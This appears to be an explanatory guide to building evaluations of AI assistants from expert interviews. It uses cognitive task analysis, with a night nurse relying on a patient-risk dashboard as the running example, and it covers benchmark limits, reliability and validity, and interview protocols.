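# Building tests of AI assistants from interviews with experts about their real work

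## What an evaluation built from expert interviews is

An evaluation built from expert interviews is meant to show whether an AI assistant helps or misleads the worker using it. Its test cases come from skilled workers' accounts of difficult situations they have handled. An AI assistant is software that uses a trained model to give workers predictions, warnings, summaries or advice but leaves the decision to them. Examples include a hospital monitor that rates patients by risk and Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, described in Scientific American, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical records.

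*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, describes a nurse on a night shift in the surgical wing of an understaffed hospital. Alarms have gone off for hours, most of them for nothing. A dashboard that rates every patient's vital signs by the second has tagged one chart "low risk", and the nurse has to decide whether to trust the tag or check on the patient. The nurse moves on to other patients, and minutes later this patient's oxygen level falls dangerously low. The algorithm had missed a heart rate that climbed slowly over several hours.

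The case is invented but ordinary. The tag is a misleading output, which means it points a worker towards a wrong judgement. The climbing heart rate is a cue, a piece of information that an expert uses to assess a situation. Cold hands are also a cue in a patient who may have sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection.

### Testing a model and testing a worker with a model

Developers mostly judge models by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that anyone can compare models on the same material. For the risk algorithm, a developer might take the records of past patients and count how often the algorithm's label matched what happened next. But at the hospital a nurse will read those labels, and the count doesn't measure how well the nurse will do with them, even if someone has also measured how well the nurse does without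 them.

Suppose the algorithm labels 90 of 100 patients correctly, a nurse working alone judges 85 correctly, and the two never err on the same patient. Both are then right about 75 patients, only the algorithm is right about 15, and only the nurse is right about 10. With these separate scores fixed, a nurse using the algorithm could get anywhere from 75 to 100 patients right. A nurse who always knew which judgment to trust would get 100, and one who always accepted the label would get 90. A nurse who rejected the label whenever only the algorithm was right, and accepted it whenever only the nurse was right, would get 75, ten fewer than without the algorithm.

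People do perform at the bad end of that range. Morey, Rayo and Woods found that nursing students and nurses judged patients far worse with the algorithm's most misleading predictions than with no algorithm, even on cases they handled easily by themselves. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Morey says, "the goal is not the best AI performance. It's the best team performance." A joint test measures the worker and the assistant together and compares the result with the worker alone. Its advocates concede in AI Frontiers that it is slower and more expensive than an automated benchmark, so a model-only score is still useful as a cheap way to rule out assistants that are plainly not good enough.

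A joint test can still go wrong if its cases are too tidy. *CIRCLE* (2026), which proposes a framework for evaluating AI in use, says that benchmarks typically measure abstract capability under optimised conditions and filter out the variation of real settings. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that scripted tests capture only prompts and responses, so they miss effects that build up, such as a growing reliance on the assistant. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) notes that a tool that ranks job applicants influences recruiters partly through which applications they see first. Measuring the ranking's accuracy will not detect that influence. A deployment-grounded evaluation is a test whose cases, users and standards come from the work in which people will use the assistant. The nurse's test should therefore include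 the false alarms and the other patients.

### What experts know and do not readily say

For a commissioned benchmark, an evaluator pays professionals to write realistic cases but doesn't first interview them about how they think. Crowdsourced tests rely on many contributors, who need not be specialists. In a synthetic benchmark, an AI model generates the cases, the users or the answers.

Experts can also serve as reviewers. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, engaged 71 experts from eight professional domains to check its tasks and rubrics (lists of scored criteria for marking an answer). The experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. Review on that scale should catch many unrealistic tasks and faulty criteria. *OfficeTown* also asked the experts about omissions, but reviewers start from what is already on the page, and it is much harder to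 notice that a cue is missing.

Long practice often teaches experts to recognize a situation rather than follow a rule, which makes their skill hard to capture. A nurse, for example, looks at a patient and is worried. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that such intuition is trustworthy where an environment has regularities and people have had long practice with feedback. Concerned that models built on electronic records may miss information that nurses have, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign*, asked nurses in four hospital units to rate their worry on a five-point scale for 3,185 patients. They found that the ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. But a rating records only that the nurse is worried, not why, and watching the nurse does not help much either. Brown, Power and Gore (2024) observe in *Cognitive Task Analysis* that an onlooker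 can see the moment of a decision and the steps that follow it, but cannot easily see the cues, pressures and past experience that produced it.

If asked for a test question about deterioration, the same nurse would probably write something like "A patient's heart rate has risen steadily for six hours. What should you suspect?" Whoever takes that test doesn't have to notice the rise among dozens of other readings or doubt a reassuring label. The nurse has already picked out the cue and dropped everything around it, probably without being aware of it, because picking out the cue no longer takes the nurse any effort.

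This argument rests on the nature of skill, and direct evidence for it is limited. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) reports that interviews about difficult cases brought out parts of nurses' expertise that existing training materials did not contain. This evidence is indirect because it concerns training materials rather than test questions, but both are expert knowledge written down on request. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* (D'Agapeyeff), written from a company that built such systems, describes eliciting expertise as simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. If a clerk's work consists of applying a published table of fees, the table is enough to write the test from. Interviews are worth doing when the judgement depends on something a person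 has learned to notice.

### Cognitive task analysis

The interviews are a form of cognitive task analysis, which Militello and Hutton (1998), in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, define as "a set of methods for identifying cognitive skills, or mental demands," that a person needs to perform a task proficiently. Most of the methods are interviews, and some add observation or the study of documents. In Militello's explanation of the name, "cognitive" refers to how people decide, solve problems and make sense of a situation, rather than to the components, such as memory or attention, that psychologists isolate in laboratories. "Task" means actual work, done by someone who has experience of it and cares how it turns out. "Analysis" means a systematic review of what the interviews and observations yield, so even a good story from an expert still has to be analyzed.

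A 2011 review classified more than 100 methods of cognitive task analysis. Two matter most for building tests. The critical decision method is a long interview that takes an expert back through one difficult case they handled, to learn what they noticed, judged and decided. Applied cognitive task analysis is a set of three shorter interview tools, based in part on the critical decision method, for people without long training in interviewing.

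People collected craft knowledge long before psychology existed. Diderot and his collaborators used interviews and workplace observation for the *Encyclopédie*, according to *Eliciting and Representing the Knowledge of Experts* (Hoffman and Lintern, 2006). The modern line begins with the psychologist John Flanagan's critical incident technique, published in 1954, which grew out of wartime studies in the US Army Air Forces' Aviation Psychology Program, as *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* recounts. The technique gathers reports of specific events in which a person's action had a clear purpose and clear consequences, and it produces a description of what people did. Cognitive task analysis kept the focus on specific events but, Brown and colleagues explain, uses them to learn how people thought. Expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions using stored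 knowledge, gave interview methods a further push because their builders had to get that knowledge from the specialist. The builders often asked for rules, because their programs ran on rules, but specialists could not express everything they knew as rules. AI researchers widely came to regard extracting this knowledge as extremely onerous.

The phrase "cognitive task analysis" emerged in the late 1970s, by Militello's account, among researchers who wanted to help novices think more like experts. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, a report for the US Navy by Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), explains that machines were taking over the predictable parts of work and leaving people with inference, diagnosis and judgement. Older forms of task analysis were built to catalogue visible behaviour and did not capture these skills well. In 1989 a group of researchers met and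 named their approach naturalistic decision making. They studied skilled people in their own settings, often short of time and with a lot at stake, whereas much laboratory research on decisions gave students carefully defined tasks. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor published the critical decision method in the same year. It worked well in practised hands but took a long apprenticeship to learn, so the Navy project produced shorter tools.

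AI evaluators now use this approach too. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes several hundred hours of interviews that followed a procedure adapted from cognitive task analysis. The researchers showed senior practitioners specific AI-generated answers and probed the cues and comparisons behind their verdicts, because asking only for abstract principles was not enough. They then used the interviews to write standards that automated judges apply to AI answers about the news. No worker uses the assistant in this test. Expert interviews can improve either a test of the model alone or a joint test of a worker and assistant, so readers of the results need to know which one the evaluators ran.

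### Reliability and validity

Any test needs to give steady results and to be about the right thing. Psychologists separate these demands.

Reliability is how consistently a method gives the same result when someone repeats it or another person applies it. In a 1987 study that Militello cites, people who had described an incident in an interview described it the same way three and five months later. Goldfarb and colleagues measure agreement between people with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their experts reached 0.72 when judging the neutrality of AI answers. A reliable account may still be false, because a person can misremember an event the same way each time.

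Content validity is how well a test's cases represent the work the test is meant to cover. The usual evidence for it is the opinion of practitioners who did not help build the test. For instance, a separate sample of nurses judged the findings of critical decision interviews to be accurate, useful and specific.

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. A construct is an explicit definition of the thing to measure. Holmes and colleagues, for example, derive the construct "over-reliance" from a manager's worry that staff lean too much on a hiring tool. To measure over-reliance, an evaluator would have to count how often recruiters accept the tool's wrong rankings. Counting every accepted ranking would be easy but nearly useless, because accepting a correct ranking is not over-reliance.

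Predictive validity is how well test results forecast what happens in real use. In Flanagan's wartime program, psychologists gave 1,000 trainees the full set of aptitude tests and kept the scores confidential until the project ended. The Association for Psychological Science reports a clear relationship between the scores and later performance. Secrecy was essential because instructors who knew the scores might have given up early on the low scorers, and the tests would then have seemed to predict failures that the scores had helped cause.

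These ideas come from experiments and standardised tests and fit interviews imperfectly. Researchers in naturalistic decision making are still working out what rigour should mean for their methods.

### The order of the work

For the nurse and the dashboard, building the test would run as follows.

1. Choose the work and the experts: night-time monitoring on surgical wards, say, and nurses who have done it for years.
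2. Interview the nurses about real cases. Write each case up as an incident account, the record of one real case as the expert described it, with its timeline and decision points.
3. Check the accounts, because memories fail and one nurse's way of working may be peculiar to that nurse.
4. Write scenarios from them. A scenario is a test case with a defined situation, the information available at each moment and a judgement to make. The heart rate appears hour by hour among the other readings, with no hint that it matters.
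5. Set the standard: decide what counts as a good judgement in each scenario, and how to score answers that fall short.
6. Test nurses with the dashboard and without it, on cases where its label is right and on cases where it is misleading.
7. Compare the results with what happens on the ward once nurses use the dashboard there, and revise the test as the work changes.

Builders can move back and forth among the early steps. If a scenario turns out to lack a laboratory value that the judgement depends on, for example, someone has to go back to the nurse who told the story. The standard should be less open to revision. Goldfarb and colleagues revise theirs while human raters still disagree over what a criterion means, then freeze it before tuning the automated judge, so that they fit the judge to the experts' standard and not the reverse.

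## Choosing the work to test and the experts to ask

### Settling the subject of the test

"Nursing" and "patient monitoring" are both too broad as subjects for a test. Before interviewing anyone, the builders should settle which worker will use the assistant, which decision it will help with, how the worker will get its help and what the consequences of a wrong decision are. For the dashboard, the worker is a nurse with, say, eight surgical patients at night, and the decision is whom to check on next. The nurse sees the risk label before seeing the patient, without asking for it. A chatbot would need a different test, even with the same nurse and patients, because the nurse would have to suspect a problem before asking about it.

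The harm an error could do determines which cases the test needs most. A false alarm wastes a few minutes on a needless trip to a bedside, but a false reassurance can lead a nurse to miss a deterioration that could kill the patient. Suppose 1,000 labels include 100 false alarms and 5 false reassurances. A random sample would contain about 20 false alarms for each false reassurance, and nurses could score well while missing every dangerous case. The builders should include a higher proportion of false reassurances than occurs on the ward, and record the real proportions so they can later estimate how often the assistant would do harm on an ordinary night.

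*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page record for choices like these. The builder names the work activity, then describes its setting: the materials and tools, the AI's role and the stage of the work at which the task begins. Next, the builder states what the work must produce for the next person to use. The builder decides which parts of that product to score only after completing these steps.

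Hua and colleagues used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, to give builders common names for activities. They grouped 8,372 task statements with a clustering algorithm, reviewed the groups by hand, and ended with 18 activities: analysis, administration, design, inspection, troubleshooting, record-keeping, teaching, procedure execution, representation, coordination, creative production, fabrication, appraisal, advising, investigation, emergency response, self-study and rule enforcement. Monitoring patients at night is partly inspection and partly emergency response. These labels are too broad to identify a particular decision, but they make it obvious that a test of night monitoring covers only part of nursing.

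When Hua and colleagues filled in the record for three published benchmarks, they found that the scores measured less than the tasks required. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the AI must write a script that uploads a file of user records. The task's six tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place, but not that the file holds the right records. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts, including one that scrambled every email address, and all three passed. They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks in the same part of the benchmark and found that in 13 of the tasks, an AI could get the source data wrong and still pass.

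OfficeQA Pro tests models with questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Hua and colleagues examined one that compares defence spending in 1940 and 1953. The scoring checks only the final number, so a model that had memorised the answer would do as well as one that found the right tables. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, they examined an assignment to build a tool for assessing grant applicants. The public rubric omits a stated requirement, that the tool work for every type of applicant. It also leaves out sign-off and archiving. Hua and colleagues do not count that as a flaw, because neither the task description nor the benchmark's stated aims included them, but it does limit what anyone can conclude about grant management. One task from each is weak evidence about OfficeQA Pro and GDPval as a whole.

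Hua and colleagues designed their record for AI systems that do the work themselves. When an AI assists a worker, the product is the worker's decision. The nurse's test should therefore score whether the nurse reached the right patient in time, and the risk label should go in the description of the setting.

### Where to look for the work

O\*NET is the easiest place to start. It lists 18,797 tasks and gives most of them an importance score, averaged over the people surveyed. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the instructions that people write for AI agents, had to discard 846 tasks that had no valid score, and lost 26 occupations entirely. A more serious drawback is that the task statements are very general. For example, one task for lawyers is analysing the probable outcomes of cases from precedent, with no detail about which cases are hard or why.

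Someone then has to invent the particulars, and may remove the difficulty in doing so. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn O\*NET tasks into cases of about 150 words, and workers then graded AI answers to them. Each case had to contain all the necessary information and call only for a written reply. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this format leaves out opening files, using software and going back and forth with other people. Workers confirmed that the cases were realistic and representative, but a realistic case can still state a cue that a worker would have to notice unaided on the job.

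Usage logs contain real requests, but not from typical users. The data in *Who Delegates to AI?* covers nearly the full range of occupations, but it comes mostly from technically sophisticated early adopters. Logs also omit the times when a worker should have consulted the assistant but didn't, and there are no logs for an assistant that nobody has installed yet.

A hospital's incident records are a direct way to find decisions with serious consequences, but staff usually file a report because something went wrong. If an experienced nurse notices a patient getting worse and calls a doctor early, there may be no incident to report, so the records can miss the skill the test is meant to measure.

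Observation and work diaries correct people's ideas of their own jobs. *Performing a Job Analysis*, a textbook chapter, warns that the activities listed as most important in a job description may take up very little of the day. But observers will probably miss rare events. If the dashboard wrongly reassures a nurse on one shift in 100, someone who observes ten shifts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. It makes sense to use O\*NET for the outline of the job, incident records to find the high-stakes decisions, and a few shifts of observation to learn what happens around them. Interviewers can then ask about the cases that left no record.

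### Work that existing tests miss

Before choosing work to test, it helps to check whether someone has already tested it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with US employment. The benchmarks cluster in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Wang and colleagues say this is largely because benchmark developers favour tasks that are easy to state and check.

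Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, measures benchmark coverage of individual work tasks. An AI model matched the prompts of 29 benchmarks to O\*NET tasks, and a task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it. By that rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks, about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. The occupation figure is generous because one covered task is enough for an occupation to count, even one like lawyer, which has 22 tasks. The threshold also doesn't account for difficulty, so a task matched by five easy prompts counts as covered while one matched by four hard prompts does not.

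In other respects the map probably understates coverage. Mercor concedes that any incomplete list of benchmarks lowers the estimate, and it also capped the number of benchmarks per field and left out those that leading models have already mastered. Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps, because it makes its money by connecting experts with AI developers. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new investment in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* to expand evaluation and training built on expert knowledge. The university researchers Wang and colleagues found a similar skew, which is some reassurance, but Mercor adapted their matching method, so the two maps may share that method's errors.

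The map has a more basic limit for testing assistants, because Mercor included only benchmarks in which the AI carries out a task and excluded those in which it answers questions or advises a user. An occupation can therefore count as covered even if nobody has tested whether AI advice helps the people who do the job.

### Asking workers what their work requires

Workers can also describe their jobs by the mental capabilities they require. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used such descriptions in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, a study supported by the consultancy Accenture, to help organisations decide which tasks to give to AI. They argue that workers are well placed to say what their own work requires, but not to predict how an opaque AI system will perform. The requirements of a job also change more slowly than AI does.

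Each participant chose the five activities that mattered most in their job, then built an imaginary "robot helper" for each by picking five capabilities from a list of 18, ranging from working memory to empathy, and dividing 100 points among them. Of the 539 people who responded, 410 passed the quality checks. They worked in six domains, ranging from warehouses to programming. Problem solving and decision making ranked at or near the top in every domain, and planning, language and several kinds of memory received the most points for nearly every activity.

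Prunty and colleagues then measured AI systems on the same capabilities. They had two AI models rate how much of each capability about 19,500 benchmark questions demanded. The two models' ratings differed so much for attention (which the list combines with inhibitory control) and prospective memory (remembering to do something later) that the researchers dropped both capabilities. They merged the remaining 16 into eight, because questions that demanded one capability tended to demand certain others. They then used a statistical model to estimate each system's level on each capability from its right and wrong answers. In this model, success depends on how far the system's level exceeds the question's demand, with the weakest capability counting most. All six systems, from Google and OpenAI, were strong on knowledge, language and social understanding and weaker on planning and on reasoning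 about objects.

A system's suitability $S$ for an activity is an average of its capabilities, weighted by the workers' points:

$$\log S = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the system's level on capability $k$, on a logarithmic scale, and $w_k$ is that capability's share of the points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities on the questionnaire. The ranking hardly changes from one activity to the next, so it doesn't help much in deciding which activity to test.

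Prunty and colleagues also admit that the weights don't show what minimum scores the work requires. Suppose planning and language have equal weight in an activity. A system that scores 4 for planning and 6 for language has a weighted average of 5, and so does a system that scores 5 for each. If the work needs a planning score of at least 4.5, only the second system can do it. If it needs 7, neither can. The workers reported how important planning is compared with other capabilities, not how much planning the job takes.

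The study does not test the claim that workers judge their own work better than they judge AI, because it checks neither kind of judgement against what happens on the job. Older research suggests that how well people judge their own work depends on what they are asked to rate. Dierdorff and Morgeson (2009), in *Effects of Descriptor Specificity and Observability on Incumbent Work Analysis Ratings*, analysed importance ratings from 47,137 job holders in over 300 occupations. Ratings of abstract things that are hard to observe, such as traits, were less reliable and depended more on who was rating. In an experiment, Morgeson (2004) found that job holders inflated statements about abilities more than statements about tasks, because they endorsed abilities that the job did not need. Detail seems to help even when people are rating activities. Dierdorff and Wilson, in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis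 Reliability*, pooled 46 studies and found that raters agreed more about specific tasks than about general activities, at least before adjustment for the number of raters and the length of the scales.

"Working memory" is a very abstract thing to rate. Even so, in the study by Prunty and colleagues, company employees and people recruited online gave activities similar capability profiles on average, with a mean correlation of 0.80. The participants could still all be wrong. They seldom chose spatial reasoning or awareness of their own thinking, and Prunty and colleagues plausibly explain that such processes are automatic and hard to report. Spotting one bad reading among dozens is probably also automatic, and attention, the capability closest to it, is one of the two that the study dropped.

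The questionnaire's section on activities will be more useful to test builders. It has separate questions about importance and hours, and the answers differ. Checking ranked third in importance and took about 10 hours a week, while computer use ranked fifth and took nearly 16. A test that sampled work in proportion to the hours spent on it would contain a lot of routine computer use. Once test builders have picked an activity, they should ask workers about particular events rather than capabilities.

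### Choosing the experts

The interviews need people who are good at the decision in question, and credentials are weak evidence of that. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave 12 licensed junior accountants simplified tasks from a Mercor benchmark. Their accuracy averaged 37% and ranged from 0% to about 90%. The group was small, but anyone recruiting by licence alone could have interviewed the accountant who scored 0%. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, got every attempt right. When tasks are this well defined, an expert may have little to add to the answer key.

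Years of service can mislead too. Kahneman and Klein's condition for trusting intuition was long practice with feedback, and a nurse who never hears what became of the patients gets only the practice. Mertens and colleagues required only six months in the occupation, which may be enough to judge whether a case looks like the job but is hardly enough to learn the signs of a rare deterioration. More direct evidence of a nurse's judgment is better. The builders could look at patients' outcomes, allowing for the possibility that the best nurses get the sickest patients. They could also ask colleagues whom they would call for a second look, or test candidates on a few past cases whose outcome is known. It is safer to use more than one of these methods, because colleagues, for example, may name whoever sounds confident.

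The experts should come from several sites. People with the same job title often do different work, and a nurse may have learned to read one hospital's monitors or to cope with one ward's staffing. When nurses from two hospitals disagree about a case, one may be mistaken, or both may be right about their own wards. The builders can only find out which if they have recruited from both hospitals. The builders should also choose the nurses themselves, since a company that sells the dashboard has a reason to send its most enthusiastic users.

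A few novices are useful for contrast. A newly qualified nurse who works through the same case as an expert will show which readings a beginner overlooks. If the beginner spots the climbing heart rate as quickly as the expert, the case does not require much expertise. Novices shouldn't set the standard for a good judgement, but they will use the dashboard too, and they may rely on it where an experienced nurse would not.

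Recruiting more experts than the interviews require also helps, because the later check of content validity needs practitioners who supplied none of the cases. On a small ward, the builders can easily interview all the good nurses in the first round and have none left for the check.

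## Interviewing experts about difficult cases

Cognitive task analysis starts from a specific event, such as a nurse's care of one patient on one night. Militello explains that going back over a real event helps experts give accurate, detailed accounts. If an interviewer instead asks a good nurse how to spot a surgical patient who is getting worse, the nurse will probably give sound but general advice, such as to watch the vital signs, look for trends, and go to the bedside if something feels wrong. Nobody could build a test case from that advice.

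### The critical decision method

Gary Klein developed the method with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco in a 1988 project with fireground commanders, the officers in charge at a fire, according to *Critical Decision Method* on his website. An interview lasts up to two hours. The interviewer takes the expert through the same incident several times and asks for something different each time.

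Before the interview, the interviewer has to learn enough about the work to follow the expert's story. Militello says this can take several weeks of reading and conversation. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a study of people who interpret aerial photographs. The researchers read about the basic concepts first so they wouldn't take up experts' time with questions like "What is limestone?"

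Klein and MacGregor (1988) argue in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* that plenty of trained people could also handle many of the problems experts handle, and that expertise often shows only on the rare problems at the edge of a field. In the first pass, the interviewer therefore asks for a difficult case in which the expert personally made the decisions.

The wording of the interviewer's request affects which cases experts describe. In a project on sepsis at Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center, a team that Militello trained asked physicians to recall a patient in whom they had suspected sepsis or found out about it later. The second option allowed for cases that the physician missed at first, which a request for "a case you handled well" would have excluded. For the dashboard, the interviewer might say, "Tell me about a patient who got worse during a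 night shift, whether or not you saw it coming." It helps to hear a couple of cases in outline before choosing one, because the first one may be a story the nurse has polished over many tellings.

The expert then tells the whole story. Sieck, in *What is Cognitive Task Analysis?*, says the interviewer should not interrupt at this stage. If the interviewer asked early on about the monitor, for instance, the nurse would learn that the interviewer cares about monitors and might focus on them in the rest of the story.

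On the second pass, the interviewer and the expert build a timeline. Hoffman's template for a shortened version of the method has one column for times and one for events, and the interviewer reviews it with the expert to collect corrections and additions. For a test, a third column would help, recording what the expert knew at each moment. Suppose the nurse sent off a blood sample at 2:00 and the result came back at 3:30. The nurse may now say that the patient "was septic by two", but nobody knew that at two, and a scenario that revealed it then would be far too easy. Militello warns that interviewers who ask detailed questions before they have a timeline sometimes end up with a jumbled account.

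The third pass takes most of the effort. The interviewer returns to each decision point, a moment when the expert's understanding changed or when someone else might have acted differently. Experts don't always experience these as decisions. A nurse might say "I went to see him first" as a plain fact, even though seven other patients were waiting. The questions below suit a night nurse, and several are adapted from Hoffman's template.

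| What the interviewer wants to learn | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Cues | What did you see, hear or feel at that point, and where did the information come from? |
| Interpretation | What did you think was going on? |
| Goals | What were you trying to achieve just then? |
| Expectations | What did you think would happen over the next hour? |
| Past experience | In what ways was this like cases you had seen before, and in what ways was it not? |
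| Rejected options | What else could you have done, and why didn't you do it? |
| Use of guidance | Did you look at a protocol or a tool, and how did you know whether to trust it? |

Interviewers can easily leave out the question about expectations, but experts often react to something that fails to happen, and they may not mention it unless asked what they expected. The interviewer also has to avoid suggesting the cue. Nearly any nurse will say yes to "Did you notice his heart rate?", and the builders will then have a cue that came from the interviewer. It is safer to ask, "What made you go back to him?"

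On the last pass, the interviewer changes the facts of the case. Sieck recommends "what if" questions, which bring out the outcomes the expert feared and the trade-offs behind a choice. They also show which cues the judgement depended on. If the nurse would have called the surgeon even with a normal temperature, the decision did not depend on the temperature. Then the interviewer asks what a novice would have missed. A concrete question is better ("What would someone six months into the job have thought at three o'clock?"), because the answer will often be a specific and tempting mistake. A test needs such mistakes, and a reassuring label from the dashboard is likely to do the most harm where a novice was already inclined to think nothing was wrong.

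According to Klein and MacGregor, the method produces a list of critical cues, a diagram of how the expert's view of the situation developed, and a classification of the strategies behind the decisions. Test builders mainly need the cues and the changes in the expert's view, which go into the incident account along with the timeline.

The questions follow no fixed order, so the interviewer has to listen, keep track of the timeline and choose the next question at the same time. Sieck says interviewers often work in pairs, which lets one take notes. The sepsis team got 23 incident accounts from 14 interviews. At that rate, collecting 60 accounts for a test would take about 37 interviews, or up to 74 hours of experts' time.

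### Applied cognitive task analysis

Each tool in applied cognitive task analysis simplifies a part of the critical decision method that beginners found hard. Interviewers can use the tools together or separately, and in any order.

The *task diagram* gives an overview of the work. The interviewer asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps and then to say which ones need difficult thinking. The interviewer draws the steps in order on a whiteboard and circles the difficult ones, all within about 20 minutes. A night nurse might list taking the handover, deciding whom to see first, doing the rounds, answering alarms, calling the doctor and writing up notes, and might say that deciding whom to see first, answering alarms and calling the doctor are the difficult steps. Militello reports that task diagrams in a study of colorectal cancer screening also showed how the process varied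 across health systems.

The circles mark what feels difficult, so they are only a rough guide to which parts of the work require expertise. If a nurse reads a patient's colour without effort during rounds, the rounds may get no circle.

The *knowledge audit* collects short examples instead of one long story, which spares a new interviewer the job of finding a rich incident. Each question asks for an example of one aspect of expertise. Reworded for a ward, the questions in Hoffman's version run roughly like this:

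- **Big picture:** What do you have to keep track of across all your patients?
- **Past and future:** When have you walked into a room and known at once how things got that way and where they were heading?
- **Noticing:** When did you spot something that others missed? Were you right?
- **Anomalies:** When did you realise that something was out of the ordinary?
- **Tricks of the trade:** What lets you get more done with less?
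- **Improvising:** When did you see a chance to do something faster or better, and take it?
- **Self-monitoring:** When did you realise that you had to change what you were doing?
- **Equipment:** When did the data or the equipment point one way and your judgement another?

After each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and what makes that part of the work difficult. The answers go into a grid that everyone in the room can see, which makes it easy to compare experts. But a two-sentence example has no timeline, so the builders can't reconstruct what the nurse knew at 2:00 and at 3:00. The audit therefore helps builders find cases but documents them poorly. Militello notes that in 2017 Borders and Klein combined the audit with the critical decision method and called the result the critical decision audit.

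In the *simulation interview*, the interviewer gives the expert a challenging case to work through, on paper or in a simulator. The expert then picks out the major events. For each event, the interviewer asks what the expert thought was happening, which cues mattered, what actions the expert took or considered, and what errors a less experienced person might make. Every expert works through the same case, so disagreements between them can't be due to differences between cases.

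The drawback is that whoever wrote the case may have left out the cue that experts use, so the tool is more useful for trying out draft scenarios than for discovering what should go into them. The interviewer should write down everything the expert asks for that the case doesn't provide. If three nurses in a row ask whether the patient's hands are cold, the case was missing a relevant detail.

### When to watch, read or listen instead

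Both kinds of interview rely on memory. *BC Protocol* (2026) contrasts them with think-aloud protocols, in which experts say what they are thinking while they do a task. Thinking aloud suits desk work that an evaluator can reproduce exactly, such as reviewing an insurance claim or a job application. It shows the order in which the expert looked at things, and knowledge of how the case ended can't distort the account. It works badly at a bedside, where a nurse would have to talk about the patient in front of the patient, and in emergencies, where talking gets in the way.

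Observation is better than interviewing for physical work, teamwork and habits that people no longer notice. A nurse may sincerely report checking the dashboard every half hour, but an observer sees the nurse turn the screen away because its alarms wake the patients. An interviewer can then ask about the screen, which might never have come up otherwise.

Documents are the quickest source for definitions, thresholds and official procedures, but they are much less useful for the knowledge that experts add. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who looked towards the downtown buildings and counted how many floors were visible below the fog. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. The rule was very useful, but no one would put it in a formal procedure. Hoffman also suggests that researchers who want to check the interviews against the official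 procedures may do better to read them only after the interviews.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes using a language model, rather than experts' own explanations, to infer their unspoken knowledge from their recorded decisions and describe it in words. This could work for a claims office with thousands of files, each containing everything the assessor saw. But a hospital ward's records often omit what the nurse reacted to. If nurses called the surgeon because a patient's hands were cold, but nobody recorded this, the model will have to attribute the calls to something else. Asking the nurses about the model's explanation in an interview would still be useful.

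### Asking about machines

The methods described so far predate AI assistants, though Hoffman's question about equipment shows that misleading machines are an old problem. The main adaptation for automated work comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. Its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) sets out a knowledge audit about how people and machines work together.

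The interview takes 90 minutes. In the first 30, the interviewer describes the planned system, asks about the expert's background, biggest challenges and current use of automation, and briefly probes one real incident. The remaining hour covers seven headings that closely follow the original audit: past and future, big picture, anomalies, noticing, self-monitoring, improvising and job smarts. Each heading except the last corresponds to qualities that designers want in a system. For example, the questions about anomalies relate to calibrated trust, which means knowing when and how far to rely on the machine. McDermott and colleagues advise interviewing at least three to five experts in every role, and preferably more, so that one or two people's experience does not skew the results.

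The guide is meant to help engineers write requirements for a system, so test builders have to change its priorities. If an expert has only an hour, McDermott and colleagues recommend shortening or dropping the questions about current automation and the real incident. That makes sense for designing a new system, but test builders need those questions. Nurses can remember being misled by monitors, infusion pumps and drug warnings, while they can only say what they would want from a dashboard that doesn't exist yet.

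Questions about those occasions should establish what the tool showed, what the expert believed and what made the difference:

- Tell me about a time when a monitor, an alarm or a program pointed you the wrong way. What exactly did it show?
- What did you think about the patient before you looked at it?
- What first made you doubt it, and how long did that take?
- How did you check? What would you have done with no time to check?
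- When did you find out only afterwards that a tool had been wrong? How did you find out?
- When have you overruled a tool that turned out to be right?

The fifth question is needed because experts like to talk about the errors they caught, and a test made only from those would contain only errors that a good nurse can catch. The last question covers the opposite mistake, where the tool was right and the expert was wrong. Without such cases, a nurse could do well on the test simply by distrusting the dashboard.

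### An invented interview

In this invented interview, the interviewer asks a surgical nurse about a night when a patient got worse and the dashboard showed no warning. The nurse remembers a man who had had a bowel operation two days earlier. "He was low risk on the screen all night, but I rang the surgeon at four because I just didn't like the look of him."

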